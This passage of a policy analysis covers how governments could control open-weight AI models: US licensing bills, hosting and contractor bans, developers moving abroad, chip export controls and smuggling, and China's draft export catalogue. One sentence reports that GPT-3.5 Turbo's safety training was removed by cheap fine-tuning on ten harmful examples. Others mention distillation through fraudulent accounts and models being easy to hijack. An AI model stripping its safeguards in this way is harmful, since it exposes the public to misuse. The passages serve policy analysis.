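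The July text adds the computing used for the original training run to the computing used for any fine-tuning the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". That makes it harder for two companies to stay below the threshold by splitting a training run. But the rule could also apply to the wrong company. Suppose an American firm lightly fine-tunes a Chinese model that was already above 10^26. On one reading, the firm becomes a frontier developer and must report on a model it did not build, while the laboratory that built it reports nothing.

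The bill also contains something like a foreign availability test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives similar information, but not by showing that a Chinese model such as Qwen would give the same answer. However, another clause covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a free Chinese model makes the help publicly available.

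Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that her November version makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. The July definitions could change again before any vote.

### The download site

Hugging Face, the most popular site for downloading open models, is an American company, and the US government has restricted foreign software through American distributors before. A 2024 law barred app stores and internet hosts from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 for each American user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores for nearly a month. People who already had the app could use it again within a day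 or so, after Trump promised to hold off on enforcing the law.

Also in 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, a few months later, from updating copies already there. Existing users could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Model weights need no updates, so the same order against Qwen would leave every downloaded copy working as well as before.

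Getting a new copy would not be hard either. Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and people can pass files directly to one another. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection. Washington could order internet providers to block ModelScope, but users could get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides the site they are visiting and costs a few dollars a month.

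An order against Hugging Face would mostly affect people who use it out of habit, such as students, hobbyists and programmers whose software fetches models from it automatically. Some of them would switch to whatever model the site still offered. The default matters a great deal for people who never look for an alternative, as it did with Netscape's weak export browser.

### Licensing publication

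Requiring permission to publish a file raises a free-speech problem in the United States, as it did when Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. That is sensible, because a government that wrongly assumes that weights are not speech could lose the whole system in court after years of relying on it.

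The argument for treating weights as speech is that they are information, and researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work. The argument against is that people can't learn ideas from weights the way programmers can from source code, because billions of numbers mean almost nothing to a person until a computer runs them. Even if weights are speech, a court might allow restrictions aimed at what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

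A Chinese company operating abroad generally has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist literature from abroad only to people who asked for it. Someone who wanted to download Qwen could cite that case. The government could cite the TikTok ruling, which upheld a national-security restriction on a foreign-controlled service mainly because of the data it collected about Americans. That reason is much weaker for a model that Airbnb runs on rented servers, because the servers need not send anything to China.

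The usual safeguards for a licensing system come from another 1965 case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, about a state board that had to approve films before they could be shown. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before a ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. FRONTIER's emergency orders meet some of this standard. They expire and include reasons, and the Secretary bears the burden of justifying them at a hearing. But the developer has to ask for that hearing, and a 45-day provisional order is long by *Freedman*'s standards. An approval rule like MONITOR's is harder to defend because it delays every covered release, including models that nobody considers dangerous.

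A licensing law could let a developer release a model if the authority does not respond within, say, 60 days. If an overworked office misses that deadline, it can still order the developer to withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall the weights of an open one. A legislature might reasonably give officials longer to review weights than hosted services, but the free-speech objection is also strongest for weights.

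### The companies that run the servers

Many businesses that use an open-weight model pay another company to run it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can provide this service. The US government could order American hosts to stop offering a particular model, and a large cloud company would almost certainly obey.

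A ban on hosting a model works best when the host offers the model as a ready-made service, because the host knows what it is running. Cloud companies also rent out bare machines, on which customers install what they like. To enforce a ban there, the company would have to inspect its customers' files or trust their word. A customer could also rename the model or fine-tune it slightly so that a simple check would miss it. Evasion would take a competent engineer perhaps a day or two, and the customer would risk losing the account unless they rented from a foreign host.

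A legislature could make hosts liable for harm done with the models they run, instead of banning models. Hosts would then have a reason to test a model before offering it, check who their customers are and watch for attacks. A developer gives up these controls when it publishes weights, but a host can restore them for everyone who uses its copy. The government would not need to keep a list of forbidden models or get foreign developers such as Alibaba to cooperate.

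Liability could make hosts too cautious. A host cannot always distinguish an attacker from a security team testing its own network, so it might refuse both. A small host might drop every foreign model rather than pay for insurance. Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, would probably protect a site that only stores weights. It is less likely to protect a company that runs the model, since that company's own computers produce the harmful answer. Congress could settle this by statute. The SAFE draft's liability rules, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, apply to developers.

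### Businesses and federal contractors

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

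The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that such models are "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of the use is hard to track. Its three company examples, which it calls illustrative, are too few to show how widespread the use is. The traffic figures from OpenRouter and Vercel are better evidence of scale, though they cover only those services. The examples are more useful for showing how companies adopt these models. A business can download a free model, adapt it and run it on American servers without leaving the kind of contract or customs record that officials would normally look for.

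The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the government to find out which models are in use, share information about threats, punish illicit distillation and build up American open models.

A contract ban can be powerful because the federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. Its reach depends on the wording. When Congress banned equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2018, it forbade agencies to buy the equipment and also to sign contracts with companies that used it, generally even if the use had nothing to do with the contract. A ban only on agency purchases would let a contractor keep using Qwen for its private customers, while a ban on contracts with companies that use Qwen would make the contractor choose between the model and its federal business.

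Large contractors would mostly comply. They already have lawyers and auditors, and a company that knowingly lies to win a federal contract can owe three times the government's losses. Honest mistakes are more likely than lies. A contractor may buy a customer-service program without knowing that its maker built it on Qwen, and the official who approves the contract may not know either. The rule would not affect companies with no federal business.

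The chairs expect removing Chinese AI models to take years and cost billions, and they use Huawei as a warning. In 2012 a House committee called equipment from Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside almost $5 billion to replace it.

That is probably too pessimistic for many uses. Replacing phone equipment means sending crews to towers, while replacing a model may mean changing a few lines of code and testing the result. In June 2026 a good deal of OpenRouter's traffic appears to have moved from other Chinese models to GLM-5.2 within a week or two. Companies that have fine-tuned a model on their own data and built products around it would need longer, but they could use the same data to adapt another model.

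### Why companies choose Chinese models

In a July letter to DoorDash, reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two chairs acknowledge that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise. They add in their report that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A ban would therefore burden companies, some of which would move to a more expensive hosted model or go without one.

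The Manhattan Institute instead proposes an incentive for American laboratories to publish capable open-weight models regularly. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The institute would grant this protection to laboratories that agree to release such models on a regular schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, so a software company cannot plan around the next one.

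This might win over a company like Airbnb without any ban. Because the weights would be public, many hosts could offer the same model and compete on price, as they do with Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder version of the idea, a bill before Congress to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

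The plan would work only if the schedule were quick, because customers who care about performance would have little reason to switch to an American model that trails Moonshot's by as much as Amazon's Ergo did. But if American laboratories have to keep pace with Moonshot, Chinese release dates will put pressure on the risk evaluations, and an evaluator who wants another two months will be accused of handing the market to China. The plan would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but each release would also give foreign developers another strong model to build on, and nobody could recall the weights.

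### A private copy

Once someone has the weights on a private machine, the government can do very little to control them. It could make possession illegal, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the copy, and a file on a disconnected hard drive gives no sign of its existence.

Running the largest models is harder to hide than storing them. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in fast memory takes 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, renting them costs $60 an hour, which an organised criminal group can afford. A domestic cloud company might notice a suspicious customer, but not if the group owns its machines or rents them abroad. The smaller versions of Qwen can run on a laptop, so using them doesn't require a cloud company at all.

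Rules for hosts and customers therefore most affect large firms, public bodies and their suppliers, because they could lose contracts and their records can be inspected. The rules also deter casual wrongdoers who would use a ready-made service but give up if it disappeared. They do little to stop a determined attacker who already has a copy of the weights, since that person plans to break a more serious law anyway.

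How much this matters depends on the harm in question. The House chairs worry largely about American users, who might come to depend on Chinese suppliers or run a model with hidden flaws. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which Chinese models were much easier for an outsider to hijack than American ones. The firms and agencies exposed to that danger would obey a ban, so a ban could protect them well. An approval gate, however, is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Removing Qwen from Airbnb's customer service does nothing to stop those people, and premise 2 is close to true for the attackers who matter most.

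## Whether developers would move abroad, and how computing power ties them down

The American government can regulate a developer in San Francisco, but the developer might leave. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to incorporate, train, release or do research in order to avoid a rule. A company can move some of these activities and keep the rest where they are, though critics of licensing often describe the choice as a single decision to stay or go. Which obligations the company escapes by moving depends on how the law is written.

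### What a company can move

| What moves | Rule it can escape | Rule that may still apply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | One for companies formed in the country | One tied to headquarters, training or sales there | Tax and legal work |
| Training | One for data centres in the country | One that follows the company wherever it trains | Chips, power and delay |
| Release | One for models offered in the country | One for training there | Lost customers |
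| Research staff | One for work done in the country | One tied to sales there | Staff who refuse to go |

Changing the place of incorporation is the cheapest way for a developer to move abroad and the easiest for a legislature to counter. American tax law already treats a foreign parent company as American if the shareholders from before the move still own at least 80% of it and it does little business in its new home country. A licensing law could use the same test.

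A company can't easily escape a release licence like the one in the MONITOR Act by moving abroad, because the licence applies to whatever the company offers to Americans. It would have to give up its American customers. A training licence is easier to avoid. If the law covers only data centres in the United States, an American company can train a model in Malaysia and sell it at home. To prevent that, Congress would have to extend the licence to American companies' training abroad or bar models trained without one from entering the country.

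### What companies did after threatening to leave

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. It would not have required a licence. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that it had not come true.

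Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so whether developers would have left because of it was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, the disclosure law, and no leading laboratory appears to have moved out because of it. That is weak evidence about licensing, since SB 53 requires much less of developers than licensing would.

OpenAI's other disputes went similarly. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. The state's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead the next month and said OpenAI had promised to stay. A threat to leave can help a company in negotiations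 even if the company would never pay to move.

Companies have been more willing to change where they release models than to move abroad. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the European Union from using its image-reading models. Meta kept its European offices and continued to sell advertising there. The weights were on public websites, so the restriction mostly affected European businesses that were careful to comply with licences.

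Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff. That December, Meta agreed to buy it. But Manus had no large training operation to relocate, because it built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

The best evidence that training can move abroad comes from Chinese developers, who rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres because US export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China. Their researchers stayed in China and worked over the internet. An American laboratory could avoid a licensing rule in the same way if the rule depended only on where the computers were.

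### The evidence from polluting industries

Economists have spent decades testing a similar fear, that strict environmental laws push dirty industries into "pollution havens," countries with lax laws.

Rema Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to see how they responded to tighter Clean Air Act rules. The rules caused regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but the firms did not favour developing countries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2004) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Imports grew most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most, but for the average industry regulation accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

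Moves within a country can be larger. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that American counties under the strictest air rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss was probably smaller. A firm can move to the next county without changing its currency, market or legal system, so a state law like SB 1047 should cause more movement than a national one.

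Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) offered one reason why the international effects are small. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move, because they depend on heavy plant or have to be near their customers. Frontier training shares some of these features.

These studies suggest that a modest increase in costs would lead companies to expand somewhat more abroad, but not to leave en masse. But the rules they describe make production more expensive, whereas a refused licence stops a product altogether, which gives a company a stronger reason to leave. The effects of a departure also differ. If 5% of steelmaking moves abroad, about 5% of the industry's pollution goes with it, but if one AI laboratory in five leaves and publishes its weights, everyone can have its best model.

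### Why large training runs are hard to move or hide

An American bill might require a licence for a training run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Finishing the run in 90 days would take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them, but would still need a large building, a big power connection and a great deal of money. An electricity company, a landlord and a chip supplier would all know about the project.

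Few suppliers can provide the graphics processors (GPUs) usually used for AI. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries had public cloud regions that offered GPUs. A laboratory leaving the United States would therefore have few places to go, and most of those would depend on chips that American export law covers.

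China is not yet a good alternative source of advanced chips. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei. He also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Computing power ties down the leading companies far more than those a few months behind, whose smaller training runs are much easier to move. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. By the same arithmetic, that takes about 1,900 H100s for 90 days and less than 3 megawatts, which would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre.

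### The rule on renting chips from abroad

On 19 November 2026 a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

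A Chinese developer therefore gains nothing by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had applied the same principle to chip sales since 2023, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May. Quartz reported at the time that Chinese AI companies might have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

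The rule also avoids the legal doubt about the Fable order, because shipping a chip across a border is clearly an export. Lawyers had questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as one. BIS regulates the shipment and makes permission depend on who will use the chip.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to a Chinese developer at the frontier, but a developer willing to stay behind the frontier and use efficient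 methods could still do useful work below the threshold.

Splitting the work between sites does not necessarily help, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one. Its rules also cover later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for a Malaysian bank and then rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily seize chips already in Johor, but it can threaten to block the operator's next order. It can also put pressure on the host country. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

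The rule would also make some moves harder for an American laboratory. Suppliers now need a US licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but customers headquartered in the United States are exempt. If a San Francisco company moved its headquarters to Singapore to avoid a training licence, it would lose the exemption, and its suppliers would need Washington's permission to ship it chips there. Moving to London or Tokyo would avoid this problem, unless Washington added Britain or Japan to the list.

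Chip licences can also carry conditions about models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that in January 2026 the agency began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, one of which applies to sellers whose customers rent out computing power. These sellers must confirm that weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation. Read strictly, that would prevent the customer from publishing the weights. It could give Washington some control over foreign open-weight models before release, but only if their developers used licensed chips and kept their promises.

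The government has meanwhile dropped a more direct control, the restriction on exporting model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had imposed it, but only on certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed the restriction.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

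Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, shows how slowly chip controls can work. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

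Commerce waited until 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence, usually refused, to buy American technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four government departments had wanted the listing for months. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

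*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, covers company records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it overstates actual sales. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that is now also on the Entity List, appears repeatedly as a customer. One $1.1 billion agreement was to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) by February 2026. Even at the lowest precision in common use, that is several times the threshold in the November rule. Reuters could not establish whether Megaspeed delivered the capacity, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

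Other chips have been smuggled into China itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

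Customs records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how customs offices classify goods can create such gaps, but this one is large.

If the median is right, smuggled chips could in principle support about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations at once. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, which would make a single large run harder. Before the newer estimate, Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to approach the computing power of the largest American cloud companies. So the controls have left China with less computing power than it would have bought without them, but enough for several strong developers.

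### Slower releases and blocks on distillation

Moonshot's forecast that the time between its releases could double assumes it loses all its overseas computing power. That has not happened, since existing services can continue during the 90 days. The forecast also comes from unnamed people familiar with the company. It is still useful evidence, because a developer that could easily replace its rented chips would have no reason to expect such a delay.

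Data centre operators in Asia seem to expect their Chinese customers to leave. The Business Times reports that they have been sounding out American clients as replacements. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Falling Chinese demand could explain some of the drop, but rental prices also fall when new chips arrive.

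Z.ai's difficulties began before the rule, partly because of the new blocks on distillation. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but a person familiar with the matter said the chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, a shortage of chips has pushed Z.ai towards methods that need fewer chips.

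American companies have several ways to obstruct distillation. OpenAI hides most of its models' step-by-step reasoning, which would make especially useful training material, and has required some business customers to verify their identity. Anthropic looks for accounts that seem to be systematically collecting training examples. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic was able to detect the practice, but only after the developers had obtained a large amount of data.

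No block can be complete, because the answers that help a customer also help someone training a rival model. A determined developer can buy access through resellers or collect answers that other people have posted. Stricter identity checks would catch more of this, but would somewhat reduce privacy and convenience for everyone else.

Blocks on distillation and controls on chips reinforce each other. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer reach a given capability with fewer experiments, so its wider use could undercut the chip controls. A developer short of both chips and good training examples has fewer ways to compensate.

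The chip controls may weaken themselves over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that tighter restrictions hurt Chinese laboratories in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. If Huawei caught up, Washington would lose control over both sales and rentals.

A licensing authority benefits most from slower rivals when it wants to hold a model back for longer than they now need to catch up, and benefits little when the hold lasts only 90 days.

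### Putting the controls in the chip

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that governments enforce rules through hardware rather than rely on restricting who may have a model. It favours a design called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the AI chip and a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. The system could prove that a company had used fewer than a set number of operations to train a model, without revealing the model or its data.

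The proposal begins with three requirements:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only as registered copies, so nobody can secretly duplicate them.
3. Chips check in periodically with an oversight authority, and lose some of their capability if they fail to do so.

This would address jurisdiction shopping, because the same rules would apply to a chip in Malaysia or Brazil. It would also make smuggling less attractive, since a stolen chip would eventually miss a check-in. Offline machines could use licences that expire and need renewal.

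The FlexHEG design does not yet exist in a form that governments could require. Secure computing environments already on the market mostly rely on ordinary processors, which are on average 12 times slower than GPUs at running models. FlexHEG's designers accept that early versions may face a trade-off between security and the complexity of the rules they enforce. Nvidia and TSMC would also have to cooperate, and Chinese manufacturers would have little reason to include a device that the US government helped to control.

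Older chips would keep working without any of this. Their share could shrink quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and every new chip complied, older chips would make up about 40% of total computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But a developer that wants to avoid the rules needs only tens of thousands of chips, a small share of the world's supply, and could find plenty of old ones to buy.

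The second requirement also conflicts with the paper's defence of open weights. If only registered copies of a top model can run, people cannot freely download and run it, which is the main point of publishing the weights. The first and third requirements avoid this problem, but they only give the authority information. To stop a training run, the authority would still need a law that lets it do so and the means to enforce that law abroad.

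### What chip controls cannot take back

All of these measures work best against new training at the largest scale. They cannot recall weights that a developer has already published, and using those weights takes far fewer chips than training them did.

Running Kimi K3 takes about 20 H100s, so a data centre could rent Chinese customers enough computing power for around 30 copies without reaching the threshold in the November rule. Smaller models don't need a data centre, and the cost of running a model keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the cost for a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

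Changing an existing model can cost even less. Researchers broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. No plausible threshold for computing power would cover a job that small, because one that did would also cover millions of ordinary users.

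## What changes when China has a gate of its own

The Chinese government can send inspectors to Chinese laboratories' offices, while the US government has to influence them through the chips they rent and the American companies that host their models. The laboratories' services inside China have faced a gate since 2023, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed to control how the largest Chinese models leave the country. The leakage argument usually assumes that these laboratories face no gate, which is roughly true of the weights they publish for foreigners.

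### The gate inside China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a government filing for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. A company normally waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept its filing before it launches. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services. Companies that build on a model someone else has filed go through a lighter local registration.

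A technical standard of February 2024, since replaced by a similar national one, set out the tests. The company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Companies were also supposed to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but the standard set no pass mark for any of this.

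The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They leave out research, internal use and services that only foreigners can reach. Moonshot therefore has to file before it offers a chatbot to people in Shanghai, but not before it posts weights on an American website.

### What the October proposal covers

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The 2025 edition has two parts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it. The first lists technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances. The second, which is much longer, lists technologies that need an export licence. Under existing regulations, officials have up to 30 working days to review an application and, once the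 exporter has a contract, up to 15 more to issue the licence.

Many online accounts of the draft correctly cite two trillion parameters and 10^26 training operations, figures that appear in an annex and not in the announcement itself. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the annex item by item. A model would be restricted if it had at least two trillion parameters, took its developer at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Developers could still export these models with a licence, so the draft's Chinese nickname, "the AI ban", is misleading for them. The ban would apply to narrower categories, such as models trained on what China calls its "core data" and then offered as a service.

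The top-ten test goes beyond the thresholds in American bills. A fixed compute threshold loses force over time, but the top-ten test always covers ten models. A successor to Kimi K2.5 that was just as cheap to train would still need a Chinese licence if it ranked high enough. However, rankings differ between evaluators, and an untested model has no rank, so a developer might avoid the test by exporting a model before anyone ranks it.

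The developer's obligations also depend on how the model reaches foreigners. The table combines the annex with the commerce ministry's explanation, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| In a light version that runs on their own devices | Outside the controls |
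| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on servers abroad that someone else controls | Ordinary licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence is close to a formality. The ministry's phrase for it means roughly "report and export at once". *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) points out that the exemption for already-public weights covers Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese search company Baidu that also has more than two trillion parameters.

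### Registration, and the DeepSeek and MiniMax "clearance"

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of any technology in the draft must first register with the commerce ministry. According to the official text in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), this covers selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and letting its owner come under foreign control. The exporter reports who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination, its intended use and the expected price. Safety test results are not among the main items listed. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* adds that companies must register exports already under way.

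Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered successfully. English-language coverage made this sound like an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained" rights to publish their models and license them overseas. The Chinese post, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, uses weaker wording, stating that they completed registration and then the open release and overseas licensing. Token Runner notes that MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October. DeepSeek had not replied to Reuters.

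The episode shows that a well-known laboratory can get through the interim procedure within a week. But registration is not a licence, so this isn't evidence that officials examined the two models and found them safe.

The comment period closed on 15 November. The announcement set no date for a final catalogue. Until the catalogue takes effect, the thresholds remain proposals and exporters only have to register.

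### What the Chinese gate is for

Under the draft, a Chinese company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but gets an automatic licence to publish the same model to the whole world. A government worried mainly about catastrophic misuse would do nearly the opposite and be strictest about open weights, since nobody can recall them.

That order makes more sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. A private transfer can give a foreign rival exclusive access to a technology, whereas publication gives no single rival an advantage and wins Chinese companies users and goodwill. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts explain the catalogue this way, saying it prevents "the outflow of core technologies". There is a precedent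 from 2020, when the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

A more recent case is Meta's purchase of Manus, which Chinese ministries began investigating less than two weeks after the news came out. In April 2026 they prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus, by then based in Singapore, announced that it was independent again. In an article on the draft, Rong Zhihui argues that the case pushed Beijing towards the new rules. The case also shows how far a determined government can reach after a company that has moved abroad, at least when the company's founders and former business are in its territory.

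玉渊谭天 groups the new AI controls into data, sensitive uses and computing power. Under the data controls, even a small model trained on data the state considers "important" would need a licence. For sensitive uses, the draft would ban the export of advanced AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The computing power controls cover items such as chip design and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips.

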